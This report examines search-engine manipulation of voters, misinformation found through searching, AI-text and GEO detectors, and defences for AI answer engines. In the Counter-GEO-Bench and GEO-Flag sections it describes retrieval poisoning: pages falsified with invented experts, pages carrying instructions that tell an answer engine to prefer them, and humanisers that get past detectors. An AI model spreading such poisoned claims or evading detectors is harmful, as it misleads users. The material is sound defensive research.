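Here *x* is the number of people who supported the candidate promoted by their search results before they searched, and *x*′ is the number who supported that candidate afterwards. The researchers add up these supporters across the groups that saw results favouring different candidates. In one experiment, 34 people saw results that promoted candidate A, and her supporters among them rose from 8 to 22. Another 34 saw results that promoted candidate B, and his supporters among them rose from 23 to 24. So *x* was 31, *x*′ was 46, and the VMP was (46 − 31)/31, or 48%.

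In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig objects that this combines two manipulations that nobody would carry out at once. The net gain was 15 people out of 68 (22%), and 14 of the 15 moved to candidate A. The search results that promoted B had almost no effect.

Zweig is right that VMP does not give the share of voters who change their minds, although newspapers have reported it that way. VMP is useful in a race between two candidates who start level, where it roughly measures the winning margin. If 24% of undecided voters switch from one candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates among undecided voters becomes 48 points. VMP does not measure the margin when there are three candidates, and Zweig gives an example in which it exceeds 100%.

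The most realistic experiment had three candidates and took place in India just before a real election, with 2,150 people who knew the candidates. The promoted candidates' supporters rose from 728 to 805, a vote manipulation power (VMP) of 10.6%. The gain was between 2% and 4% of everyone in each group. Zweig says Epstein and Robertson reached their 20% by leaving out people who had supported the promoted candidate and then abandoned him. Epstein has often said that the shift can reach 80% in some groups. That figure comes from one of many subgroups the researchers examined, and Zweig compares this to throwing dice until a lucky run turns up.

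A shift of 2% to 4% could still decide a close election. However, Epstein's later papers have kept the larger numbers. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, from 2025, repeats the claim that biased results can shift "between 20% and 80%" of undecided voters. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* lists a series of full or partial replications since 2015. The replications support the claim that an effect exists, but they do not answer Zweig's criticism of how it is measured.

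It is also unclear whether the order of the results causes the effect. In the original experiments, the promoted candidate's pages came first and also dominated the first page. Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, varied only the order. They recruited people with mild opinions on debated topics, such as whether zoos should exist, and gave them ten results with equal numbers for and against. Most participants changed their attitude somewhat after reading, but the order made no detectable difference. An exploratory analysis suggested that people moved towards whichever view was more common among the pages they opened.

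If this is right, a propagandist gains more from several pages among the first ten results than from a single page in first place. Epstein and Robertson controlled the whole list, as a search company could. An outsider can usually do that only in a data void. It is unclear whether an AI answer, which offers one view in place of ten pages, would give a propagandist similar influence. The answer box in Epstein's 2022 experiment did not clearly persuade more people. The VMP was 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

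### When checking a story makes people believe it

Teachers and social media companies often advise people to search online when they doubt a story. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments that tested this advice with Americans. The researchers chose popular articles from mainstream and low-quality sites, usually within two or three days of publication, and had six professional fact-checkers judge them at the same time. Participants could rate each article "true" or "false or misleading", or say they could not tell.

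In the first and fifth experiments, one group searched before rating an article and another rated it without searching. In the other three, people rated an article, searched, and then rated it again. The table shows how many percentage points searching added to the share of people who rated an article as true.

| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
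| 2. Same people, before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 (may be chance) |
| 3. As 2, but three to six months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. As 2, with articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (may be chance) |
| 5. Separate groups, with searches recorded | +10.7 | +15 |

The rise in the first experiment was a 19% increase in the chance that someone would believe a false story. In the second, after searching, 17.6% of people who had correctly rated a story as false changed their answer to true, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed a story changed their answer to false.

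Belief in true articles also rose, and in both experiments with separate groups it rose by more than belief in false ones. Searching therefore seems to have made people more trusting in general, and the experiments do not show that it left them worse at telling true stories from false ones. The other three experiments had results less favourable to searching, but they had no comparison group that rated an article twice without searching, and simply seeing a story a second time may make it more believable.

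The fifth experiment helps explain the effect. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their Google results. When they checked a false story, 38% saw at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15% when they checked a true one. Aslett and colleagues found that belief in false stories rose among people whose results included a substantial share of unreliable sites, but found no rise among those who saw only very reliable sources. People's own choice of search terms affected what they saw, so the experiment doesn't prove that the unreliable results caused the belief.

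Searches that copied an article's wording were more likely to return unreliable sites. About 9% of searches repeated the article's headline or web address, and 77% of these returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to search this way. One false article warned of an "engineered famine" in the United States. Among searches that included the word "engineered", 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of the searches for "famine" without "engineered" did. The phrase was a small data void, and readers took it from the story they were trying to check.

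Narrow search terms can also keep people from changing their beliefs. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with Google, ChatGPT and other tools. People's beliefs influenced the terms they searched for, and the narrow results they got then gave them little reason to change their minds.

Searching online does not always increase belief in misinformation. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos about the pandemic and then looked for information online. Afterwards, they found the videos and the speakers less credible. Extensive coverage of the pandemic cannot fully explain this result, because searching increased belief in false COVID-19 articles in the fourth experiment by Aslett and colleagues. The YouTube study was also much smaller than theirs.

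In all these experiments, participants had already seen the false claim because the researchers showed it to them. The five by Aslett and colleagues also took place before Google put AI Overviews above its results. An overview might reverse the effect if it summarised a fact-check, or strengthen it if it repeated the false article.

### The case that the fears are overblown

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay have argued since 2023 that people overestimate AI's effect on misinformation. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), they return to the argument after the 2024 elections, in which the large effects many had predicted did not appear. They think lying politicians did more damage than AI.

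One argument is that the amount of misinformation people read depends more on demand than on supply. Before generative AI, the web already contained more false stories than anybody could read, and anyone could make another by writing a false sentence or giving an old photograph a new caption. Adding more matters only if people want more than they can find. Most people get their news from a few sources they trust, while a small group with strong motives seeks out most of the misinformation that gets read. AI can write articles for that group but can't make other people read them.

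Simon and Altay add that even people who pay attention are hard to persuade. An analysis of 49 field experiments on American campaigning found an average effect of zero on whom people voted for in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters each saw an average of 754 political adverts over eight months, with very little effect. Simon and Altay also point out that friends and relatives make mistakes, as chatbots do, and that people rarely change their politics because of such mistakes.

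This is a strong case against the idea that cheap articles will swing national elections, but it is weaker on other kinds of harm. Simon and Altay themselves note that fact-checks reliably correct people's factual beliefs but hardly affect how they vote. A false page might likewise convince somebody that a supplement clears the lungs or that a company is genuine, without affecting any election. Aslett and colleagues measured factual beliefs like these, so their results and those of the campaign experiments can both be right.

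The argument about attention also fits adverts better than search. An advert interrupts people who are doing something else, whereas a search result reaches somebody who has just asked about the subject. Many people who check a story want to know whether it is true, and they may find a false page without wanting misinformation. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more influence in data voids, but they see no reason for it to do better there than false pages written by people. That seems right for any one void, but with AI a single operator can afford to fill hundreds of them.

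Some of Simon and Altay's evidence is quickly going out of date. They expected little harm from chatbots partly because only 7% of people used AI for news in 2025. By August 2026, millions of people were using chatbots to find and create information about elections, according to *How AI is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). Simon and Altay also cite experiments in which conversations with a language model changed people's minds about conspiracy theories and vaccines. They suggest that the models persuaded people mainly by giving them accurate facts, which would make it harder to persuade people of falsehoods, but they call this an open question.

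Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections, we're still working in the dark* agrees with the sceptics that very little evidence supported the alarm before the 2024 American election. The lack of evidence also makes it hard to conclude that the harm is small.

Simon and Altay rely mostly on research into adverts and news habits, while the people who warn about AI rely mostly on counts of pages and answers to test questions. Neither kind of evidence shows how often ordinary users get false answers to their own questions, or what those users believe a month later. The companies that run the engines could use their logs to measure how often people ask about a known false claim, what answers they get and whether they open a source. Measuring the effect on beliefs would require a survey of the same people, with a comparison group that had asked the same question and received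 an accurate answer.

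## Detecting manipulated pages and filtering them out

A search engine can keep a false page from readers without knowing what they would have believed, but it has to recognise the page first. Detection tools test for four different things, and people often mistake the result of one test for the result of another.

| Question | Signals | Why the signals can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI write the page? | Wording typical of language models | Many accurate pages are AI-written |
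| Did someone optimise it for AI answers? | Added statistics, quotations, citations and confident phrasing | Careful writers use these too |
| Is it false, or does it support propaganda? | Its claims, checked against other evidence, and the publisher's record | Reputable outlets sometimes publish such pages |
| Does it belong to a coordinated network? | Owners, servers, advertising accounts, titles or posting times shared with other pages | Networks also publish accurate pages |

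A filter that removes AI-written pages can miss disinformation. The Insider used AI detectors on the site that published the false story about Olena Zelenska's Bugatti. They classed the site's other articles as AI-written, but not the Bugatti story, so such a filter would have removed the background articles and left the false story online.

### How AI-text detectors work

Some detectors measure perplexity, which is how unlikely the words of a text are according to a language model. If the model gives every word in a passage a 1 in 20 chance, the passage has a perplexity of 20. Language models tend to pick likely words, so their writing usually scores low. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tested three commercial detectors in June 2026, GPTZero combines perplexity with "burstiness", which is how much perplexity varies across a text.

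Pangram, the detector that NewsGuard uses, is a neural network trained on examples of human and AI writing. Many AI texts have obvious giveaways, such as overuse of the word "delve", so the network soon learns nothing more from them. The *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) describes a remedy called hard negative mining. The developers find documents that the network misclassifies, have language models write new texts based on them, and retrain the network on the harder examples.

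Epoch AI's test used 495 passages by 99 authors, all published before 2022. Three recent models wrote 297 passages from a short prompt and another 297 when given five samples of an author's work and told to imitate the style.

| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed, short prompt | AI passages missed, style imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
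| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% |

A detector that wrongly flagged 0.6% of human writing would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on the 495 passages, so a perfect score on this test does not rule out occasional false positives. Pangram missed 25% of the imitations of scientific writing but only 1% of the imitations of fiction.

Other laboratory tests have similar results. Allaham and Diakopoulos found that Pangram and GPTZero detected all 200 texts written by recent language models. In a comparison by Jabarian and Imas (2025), Pangram was the only detector that could keep its false-positive rate to 0.5% without losing accuracy on AI text. GPTZero objects that Jabarian and Imas read the wrong field in its output, and its detector ranked first when the company repeated the test itself. The Decoder (2026) reports that Pangram has since released version 4, which the company claims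 makes one mistake per 24,000 documents.

### Where the detectors fail

Detectors do worse on the open web than in these tests. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested a free, open version of Pangram on web pages archived before 2022, nearly all of which people must have written. The detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language, compared with 1% on standard test sets. The commercial version may be more accurate.

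Researchers who know these error rates can correct for them. Visokay and colleagues did so and estimated that 32.8% of English-only pages in August 2026 contained AI-written or AI-edited text. Pew Research Center's figure for English pages a month earlier was 10%. Visokay and colleagues count edited text and allow for AI text that detectors miss, but it is unclear how much of the gap this explains.

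A light edit by AI can be enough to trigger a detector. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) had a language model refine abstracts of scientific papers from 2013 to 2015, none of which the detector Pangram had flagged before the edit. Pangram flagged 64% of the refined versions. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, it flagged 80%. A newspaper whose reporters use AI to tidy their prose could therefore look much like an AI content farm to a detector.

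People who want to avoid detection can use "humanisers", tools that reword AI text to make it look human. In the same study, detectors missed more than 96% of AI-written abstracts after they had been humanised. Pangram, however, says version 4 of its detector catches 98.83% of AI text from 13 common humanisers. The two figures could both be right if the tests used different humanisers or versions of the detector, but Pangram's is a company's claim about its own product.

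Detectors can also miss text from new language models until they are updated. When Pangram released version 3.3, it acknowledged that its detector had been mistaking some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models for human writing. This probably matters less for the Storm-1516 network if it still relies on versions of Llama 3, which detector companies have had years to study. Translation may be a bigger weakness. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that Pangram's documentation for version 4.1 puts AI translations outside the detector's scope, and the Pravda network fills most of its sites with machine translations.

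Even a perfect detector of AI text would be a poor filter for disinformation because many harmless sites use AI. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 27.5% of pages on the web's least-linked sites contain AI text, compared with 11.6% on the most-linked ones. The least-linked sites belong mostly to small businesses, local groups and individuals. A search engine that removed every page with AI text would harm these publishers most.

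### What human review adds

NewsGuard uses Pangram to judge whole sites, not single articles. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 4.5% of human-written articles. In a sample of 20 such articles from one site, it would flag about one on average, so chance alone is very unlikely to produce ten flags. But errors tend to cluster, so a site that publishes in two languages, or whose editors polish every article with AI, could collect many false flags.

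NewsGuard's analysts can remove such false positives. They also judge disclosure and presentation, which can't be assessed from an article's text alone. Their review can't catch sites that the software missed. NewsGuard's announcement of the system gives no combined error rate for the software and analysts.

NewsGuard checks separately whether a site's claims are true. It found that an AI content farm called CitizenWatchReport was the source of a false report that two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. Russian state media amplified the claim, which then spread to large social media accounts in the United States.

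### Telling optimised pages from AI-written ones

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) leaves different traces from AI authorship, because a person can optimise a page by hand and a language model can write one without optimising it. In *GEO-Flag*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) built a set of test pages to separate the two. They chose 400 questions about health, finance, technology and travel, and for each found a page that had not changed since before October 2022, when neither ChatGPT nor the term GEO existed. Language models then produced two more versions of each page, one with polished grammar and phrasing and one written as a new article from a summary of the page. This gave 1,200 ordinary pages, with equal numbers of human-written, AI-polished and AI-written ones.

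The researchers made another 2,000 pages by applying eight kinds of optimisation to the human-written and AI-written pages. Some methods added statistics, quotations and citations, and others inserted instructions telling the AI answer engine to prefer the page. Two people optimised 200 of the pages by hand. The researchers put all versions of a page in the same set when they divided the collection for training and testing, so no detector could do well by recognising an article it had been trained on.

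They scored detectors mainly by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged pages that really are optimised) with recall (the share of optimised pages that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector would have an F1 of 1, but a program that flagged every page would score 0.770, because 602 of the 962 test pages were optimised (giving a precision of 0.626 and a recall of 1). Scores in the 0.8s are therefore only modestly better than flagging everything.

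Pangram scored 0.876, although its makers did not design it for this task. The published figures imply that it flagged 97 of the 120 ordinary pages that AI had written, but only 10 of the 240 that were human-written or AI-polished. It was mostly recognising AI authorship, which happened to go with optimisation in much of the test set. On pages that people had optimised by hand, Pangram found half and GPTZero found 7%. (The ten false flags also mean that Pangram passed at least 110 of the 120 polished pages, so not every light edit sets it off.)

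Programs trained on the test collection's own examples picked up the same habit. Chu and colleagues reduced it by training a small language model, ModernBERT, on pairs of pages. The model gives each page a score *z*, which is higher the more optimised the page seems. Besides the usual penalty for wrong labels, training adds two others:

- For a page and its optimised version, the penalty is max(0, 2 − (*z*(optimised) − *z*(original))).
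- For a page and its AI-polished version, the penalty is |*z*(polished) − *z*(original)|.

Suppose an original page scores −3, its optimised version −1.5 and its polished version −2.6. Optimisation raised the score by 1.5 instead of the required 2, so the penalty is 0.5. Polishing should have left the score unchanged but raised it by 0.4, which adds 0.4 to the penalty. Both pages in a pair come from the same original text, so the model cannot use signs of who wrote it to tell them apart. Training on the polished pairs also teaches the model to ignore traces of language-model editing.

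Training on pairs raised ModernBERT's F1 from 0.862 to 0.944. It also narrowed the gap in false-positive rates between AI-written and other ordinary pages from 26 percentage points to 11. The remaining gap matters when the detector runs on real search results.

### How many search results are optimised

Chu and colleagues ran the improved detector on pages that Google and Gemini had returned for 1,000 real users' queries, using lists published by Grossman and colleagues. They could retrieve 10,095 of the 13,985 pages in late July 2026. The detector flagged 898 of these, or 8.9%. The rate was 8.1% for Google's ordinary results and 9.1% for Gemini's sources.

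Some of those flags must be wrong, and some optimised pages must have gone unflagged. If *p* is the true share of optimised pages, *r* the detector's recall and *q* its false-positive rate, then the flagged share *f* is *pr* + (1 − *p*)*q*. Rearranging gives

*p* = (*f* − *q*) / (*r* − *q*)

In a separate test by Chu and colleagues, the detector found 250 of 281 optimised pages (*r* = 89.0%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 281 ordinary ones (*q* = 1.1%). With these rates the corrected share is still 8.9%, because about 98 false alarms offset about 99 missed pages. This estimate is less solid than it seems, because the ordinary pages in that test all dated from before October 2022 and so were written by people. The test therefore didn't measure how often the detector wrongly flags ordinary pages written by AI.

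The detector's recall was 91.7%, but it wrongly flagged ordinary pages more often when they were AI-written. The scores from the main test imply that it wrongly flagged 2 of the 240 human-written or AI-polished pages (0.8%) and 14 of the 120 AI-written ones (11.7%). Real search results include AI-written pages, so the corrected estimate depends on how many of the ordinary pages in those results were AI-written.

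| Ordinary pages in the search results | False-positive rate | Corrected share of optimised pages | Share of the 898 flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All human-written (separate test) | 1.1% | 8.9% | 89% |
| 14% AI-written | 2.4% | 7.3% | 76% |
| One-third AI-written (main test) | 4.4% | 5.1% | 53% |
| All AI-written | 11.7% | 0% | 0% |

The 14% in the second row is Graphite's estimate of the AI-written share of articles in Google's results in June 2025, so about 7% is a reasonable guess for optimised pages. The error rates are uncertain because they are based on only a few mistakes. Three false alarms in 281 pages are consistent with a true false-alarm rate of 3%, which would lower the first estimate from 8.9% to 6.9%.

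False positives are a greater problem in search results than in the tests because most search results are ordinary pages. In the separate test, where half of the pages were optimised, 98.8% of the detector's flags were correct. With the same error rates, only 89% of its flags would be correct in search results. With the error rates from the main test, little more than half would be correct.

The flagged share also rose with the year a page was last modified, from 7.0% for 2024 to 16.4% for 2026. Some of this rise may only reflect the spread of AI writing, which makes false alarms more common. False alarms can't easily explain the whole rise, because even if every ordinary page from 2026 were AI-written, the corrected share for that year would be 5.9%. However, only a fifth of the pages had a usable date, and a page modified in 2026 may have been optimised earlier.

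The test pages came from Wikipedia and 13 other sites, such as the BBC and Nature, while the search results included shops and videos. The detector flagged none of 613 Wikipedia pages but 11 of 54 Amazon pages. It may be flagging ordinary sales copy, which was full of confident claims and figures long before GEO, although Amazon does advise sellers on how its AI shopping assistant reads their listings.

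Chu and colleagues stress that optimisation is not malicious in itself and that their tool should not be used to remove pages automatically. They also rated 69% of the links in the flagged pages as hard to verify, mostly because they led to sites with little editorial accountability. That rating describes the publisher, so a link to a personal blog can still support an accurate statement.

### Whether a page supports propaganda

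No tool can tell from wording alone whether a claim is false, since that depends on facts outside the page. In *SWARM*, Tonneau and colleagues tested detectors on a narrower question, whether a page supports a given pro-Kremlin narrative. They compared the detectors' verdicts on 2,183 search results with those of their coders. Two coders read each page in English translation, and a third settled disagreements.

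The simplest detector was a blocklist compiled from four public lists of propaganda sites. It caught only 35% of the 388 pages that supported the narrative, and 57% of the pages it flagged did not support the narrative, giving an F1 of 0.39. Of the 251 supporting pages it missed, 69% were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. One was a commentary in the German newspaper taz arguing that sanctions barely hurt Russia and were backfiring on Europe.

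A columnist can hold that view without any link to the Kremlin, and one such article would not justify putting taz on a blocklist. Some of what the study counts as failures of the blocklist are therefore cases where it worked as its compilers intended.

Language models that read the pages did better. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, reached an F1 of 0.73 on the original texts and 0.71 on the translations. Smaller models often flagged a page just for discussing a narrative. Human coders made a similar mistake. In 62% of the cases where two of them disagreed, the third decided that the page did not support the narrative. Agreement between coders was only moderate (0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so part of the models' apparent error may come from debatable labels.

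An F1 of about 0.7 can be good enough for estimating a total but still bad for judging individual pages. On the translated pages, GPT-5.4 had a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.69. It therefore flagged about 367 pages, close to the true total of 388, but roughly 99 of those flags were wrong and it missed roughly 120 supporting pages.

The total would be far too high for more typical searches. The 99 false flags amount to 5.5% of the pages that did not support a narrative. If only 2% of an ordinary user's results supported a narrative, a model with these error rates would flag 6.8% of the results, more than three times the true share, and four in five flags would be wrong. Tonneau and colleagues therefore advise researchers to correct for a model's errors before reporting how much propaganda a search engine returns.

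### Whether a page belongs to a network

Shared traits are evidence that pages or sites belong to a network. VIGINUM traced the Pravda sites through their common servers and templates, and GEOHunter used titles and posting times to map paid placements in China.

A search engine that identifies a network can act on all its sites at once without judging each article. However, it may wrongly flag ordinary publishers that share some of these traits. Two unrelated sites may use the same template or hosting company, and newspapers that buy stories from the same news agency publish identical titles within minutes of each other. GEOHunter wrongly accepted most of the few ordinary accounts in its check. Network evidence also doesn't help detect copies on independent sites, such as the MSN copy of the Bugatti story that reached the top of Google's results.

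### Filtering pages before the model answers

AI answer engines can check pages after retrieving them but before the model uses them. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) cites a study in which AI search systems filtered out 98.2% of traditional SEO spam at retrieval but let through tricks aimed at language models. The paper introduces a test of defences against falsified pages that look like good ones.

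The researchers started with 1,000 questions, each with five pages from Google's results. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote one page in two versions, both using generative engine optimisation (GEO) equally heavily. One kept every fact, and the other repeated a false claim at least three times, backed by invented experts, studies or statistics. The researchers discarded rewrites that were clumsy or strayed too far from the original, which left 250 questions, and removed three more after checking them by hand. A defence that blocks both versions is only detecting optimisation, so the pairs test whether it can tell honest publishers from dishonest ones.

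For each question, the test system split the five pages into short passages and gave up to 12 of the most relevant ones to one of three open models. An answer scored 1 if it stated the false claim as fact, 0.5 if it hedged or also gave the truth, and 0 if it was correct. The attack success rates below are averages of these scores, so they are higher than the share of answers that stated the false claim as fact.

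| Defence | Attack success | Cost when the page was honest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | None |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 54.0% | Blocked 0.3% of passages |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 52.5% | Blocked 0.5% of passages |
| NeMo Self-Check (Nvidia), two models | 51.1% | Refused 4.9% of questions on Qwen |
| C-GEO Guard | 29.2% | Blocked 2.2% of passages |

The side effects in the table are for honestly optimised pages, except NeMo's, which are for unaltered pages. On the third model, Llama 4, NeMo refused to answer 98.4% of questions when the pages were unaltered. NeMo checks whether an answer agrees with the retrieved passages, so it does little to help when the passages themselves contain the false claim.

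Granite Guardian and Llama Guard screen for harmful content such as abuse or dangerous instructions, and a false sentence in a polite article contains neither. Filtering with Granite Guardian made Llama 4's answers worse for 74 questions and better for 57. Zheng and colleagues suggest that it sometimes removed an accurate passage that contradicted the false claim.

C-GEO Guard, the researchers' own defence, is a small model that converts each passage into a list of 768 numbers. It was trained to place falsified passages close together and away from honest ones. The researchers averaged the positions of falsified passages for each of eight types of manipulation, such as invented endorsements or fake studies. C-GEO Guard blocks a passage if it lies close enough to any of these averages, without checking whether its claims are true.

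C-GEO Guard seems to do little harm to honest publishers. It blocked 2.2% of passages when the rewritten page was honestly optimised and 2.3% when it was unaltered, so honest optimisation did not raise the blocking rate. The accuracy of answers hardly changed, but readers can still get the facts from the remaining pages when a page is blocked, so accuracy does not measure the harm to that page's publisher.

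That problem gets worse when attacks are rare. Suppose one question in 100 retrieves a falsified page, and each answer uses about 11 passages, as in the test system. In 1,000 answers, C-GEO Guard would block about 250 passages from the searches with no falsified page. In the ten searches with one, it would block about nine more passages than usual. An engine could reduce the damage by checking only subjects with few reliable pages (data voids), though a mistake there would do the most harm to an honest page.

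The protection also weakened when the attacker's instructions changed. Zheng and colleagues trained C-GEO Guard on falsified pages produced by the same language model, and to the same instructions, as the original test pages. It did even better when GPT-5.5 followed those instructions, cutting attack success from 55.7% to 22.1%, although the accuracy of answers based on honestly optimised pages dropped by about four percentage points. With new instructions that did not require the lie to appear three times, it cut attack success only from 50.6% to 34.4%. The researchers did not test it against attackers who knew how it worked or who published several false pages at once, as propaganda networks do.

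### When the defence treats optimisation as the attack

In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) report a much larger reduction, from 50.3% to 6.2%, but they define an attack differently. For each question, they took ten pages and rewrote one with a GEO method that left its facts unchanged. The attack succeeded if the answer used the rewritten page as a source, whether or not the page made a false claim.

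GEO Defender defends against rewritten pages in two stages. First, a ranking model learns to put the original page and another relevant page above the rewritten one. Then the language model that writes the answer receives written lessons on which sources to trust, drawn from earlier successes and failures. With GPT-5.5, the ranking stage alone cut the attack success rate from 45.5% to 10.1%, and both stages together cut it to 5.0%.

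To measure the defence's side effects, Li, Shao and colleagues calculated how much the answers used the other pages, as a percentage of their use when no page had been rewritten. Across five models, this was 87.8% without the defence and 94.1% with it, so publishers who had not optimised gained on average. For GPT-5.5, however, it fell slightly, from 89.7% to 86.7%. Simply warning GPT-5.5 about manipulated sources worked much worse, because it reduced the use of other pages to 71.7% and the attack success rate was still 36.4%.

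The measure doesn't account for the effect on the publisher of the rewritten page. A clinic that adds accurate statistics and references to its advice would count as an attacker, and GEO Defender would push its page down. A fair defence might just cancel the advantage from optimisation and return the page to its earlier position. GEO Defender's training goes further and teaches the ranking model to prefer another page over the rewritten one. The main results don't include how often answers used the page before the rewrite, so they don't show whether the clinic would end up worse off than if it had done nothing.

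GEO Defender would probably be of little use against a false page written in a plain style, because it learned to recognise optimisation rather than falsehood. Such a page would struggle against well-optimised pages on a popular subject, but it would have hardly any competitors in a data void.

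## What search engines, AI companies and governments have done

A defence such as GEO Defender can demote an honest page just because somebody optimised it. Google's spam rules depend instead on the publisher's purpose. In its guidance on AI-generated content, Google (2023) told site owners that it rewards useful pages however they are made, and noted that software had long written weather forecasts and sports scores. It also said that using AI mainly to manipulate rankings is spam.

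### The rules of 2024

In March 2024 Google added three rules against methods that both advertisers and propagandists use.

The first policy, on scaled content abuse, covers pages produced in bulk mainly to manipulate search rankings. It extends the 2023 guidance on automation to pages written by people. Google's examples include translating or rewording other sites' material without adding value, and setting up several sites to hide how much one publisher produces. The Pravda network's machine-translated Telegram posts fit the policy if its operators are trying to rank in search results, which is uncertain.

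Expired domain abuse means buying a lapsed web address and filling it with content of little value to readers, mainly to manipulate search rankings. One of Google's examples is casino pages on the former site of an elementary school. AutoBait's operators seem to have done this when they filled lapsed domains with AI-written slideshows. Brown Brothers Media bought publications that were still running, so this rule would not cover its purchases, though the rule on scaled content might cover what it did with them.

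Site reputation abuse means publishing an outsider's content on an established site, such as payday loan reviews on an educational site, mainly so that it ranks well because of the site's reputation. Google exempts syndicated news and sites designed for users' own posts. These exemptions probably cover two of the false stories that ranked best. The story that Olena Zelenska had bought a Bugatti reached the top of Google's results on MSN, which republishes other outlets' articles, and Jon Goodey used LinkedIn to publish his article about a Google update that didn't exist.

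Google looks for violations with automated systems such as SpamBrain, and its staff review some sites by hand. If staff demote or remove a site, which Google calls a manual action, they notify the owner, who can fix the problem and ask for another review. An owner who moves the same material to new addresses may also lose access to features such as Discover. According to Google's *spam updates*, recovery from an automated demotion can take months because its systems have to detect that the site now complies. Demotion or removal is a serious threat to a business with one valuable site, but much less serious for an operator who can register another domain the same day.

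### False pages that are not spam

The site that published the Bugatti story, Vérité Cachée, consisted mostly of AI-written articles. Google could have removed the site for scaled content abuse if it concluded that the articles were there to manipulate rankings. But they may have been there only to make the site look like a newspaper, and the Bugatti story was a single article, probably written by a human. Other sites that repeated the story in good faith broke no spam rule. The rule on scaled content abuse also covers accurate pages, so a company that generated 5,000 accurate pages about train times just to attract search traffic could have them all removed.

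The closest thing to a rule against false content in Google's spam policies is the section on scams, which covers sites that intentionally display false information about a business or service. The website of Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, which claimed 850 employees who did not exist, seems to fall under this section, but a political lie would not unless it was part of a scam.

Google deals with most other falsehoods through ranking. In its 2023 guidance, it said that its systems favour reliable sources over pages that contradict a well-established consensus on important topics, and give reliability more weight for health, civic and financial information. This works best for old falsehoods about much-studied subjects. A new claim, such as the story that Zelenska had bought a car, has no established consensus to contradict.

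In January 2025, Axios reported that Google had told the European Commission it would not build fact-checks into search results or ranking, although a voluntary EU code on disinformation proposed this. Google argued that doing so was neither appropriate nor effective for its services. The argument is reasonable for new stories, which can spread widely before anyone has checked them, but weaker for claims that fact-checkers have already debunked many times.

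### The spam updates of 2026

Google runs its spam systems constantly and announces an update when it makes a notable improvement. Its status dashboard lists spam updates that began on 24 March, 24 June and 18 August 2026, each of which took less than three days. The August update applied to all languages and countries. Google did not say what kind of spam it targeted and announced no new rules with it, according to PPC Land's *Google's third spam update of 2026 hits every language and region* (2026).

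The idea that the August update targeted mass-produced AI pages comes from people outside Google. Search Engine Journal's *Reports Indicate Google’s Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* collected comments from site owners and SEO specialists. One in Japan reported that fully automated sites had fallen while some sites started by hand and automated later had survived, but warned that the sample was small. Others said their AI-written pages had done better after the update. The article also mentions a recent Google research paper on a system for finding and shutting down networks of AI-generated spam, but the paper's publication does not show that Google used the system in August.

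In GSQi's *Google’s August 2026 Spam Update* (2026), the SEO consultant Glenn Gabe describes four unnamed sites that fell in the rankings. One lost its rankings for more than 200,000 search queries. Another, with 1.5 million pages in Google's index, lost rankings even in sections written by real users. All four sites had produced pages in bulk, and two had padded them with text that a detector classed as AI-written. Gabe adds that a site hit by a spam update can also drop out of AI Overviews. Because he chose sites that had fallen, his cases cannot show how many similar sites kept their rankings.

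The largest measurement came from the SEO company SE Ranking, which tracked 100,000 American search phrases. According to Luxury Bazaar's *Google August 2026 Spam Update* (2026), a retailer's summary of other people's research, 16.7% of the pages in the top ten before the update fell out of the top 100. In a five-day period in July with no update, 9.2% did. If nothing else changed, the difference suggests that the update pushed about one in 13 top-ten pages out of the top 100. SE Ranking did not compare the pages that fell with those that replaced them, so it could not tell what Google had penalised.

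A smaller Spanish study, also in Luxury Bazaar's summary, followed eight web projects. They lost 10.8% of their top-ten rankings during the update, compared with 5.6% in an ordinary week. Nearly all of the increase came from one events project, and without it the difference was within normal variation.

There is good evidence that the August update removed many highly ranked pages, and some evidence that mass-produced pages were among them. None of these studies checked whether the pages that fell were false. They also covered only the days around the update, and Bevendorff and colleagues had found that affiliate spam tended to gradually return between earlier updates.

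### Manipulating AI answers becomes spam

In May 2026 Google expanded its definition of spam to include attempts to manipulate AI responses in its search engine. Ticong (2026), in *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, reports that Google says the new wording only clarifies rules it already enforced. The change came after the BBC reporter Thomas Germain showed that AI answers would repeat claims about a hot dog contest he had invented.

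The new wording fills part of the gap between manipulation and falsehood. Germain built no link scheme and published only a page or two, but he set out to mislead AI systems and said so. A propagandist with a single page would not admit this, so Google would have to infer the purpose. It is also unclear how far honest publishers may go, because adding statistics to a page so that AI Overviews will cite it is an attempt to influence an AI response, whether the statistics are accurate or made up.

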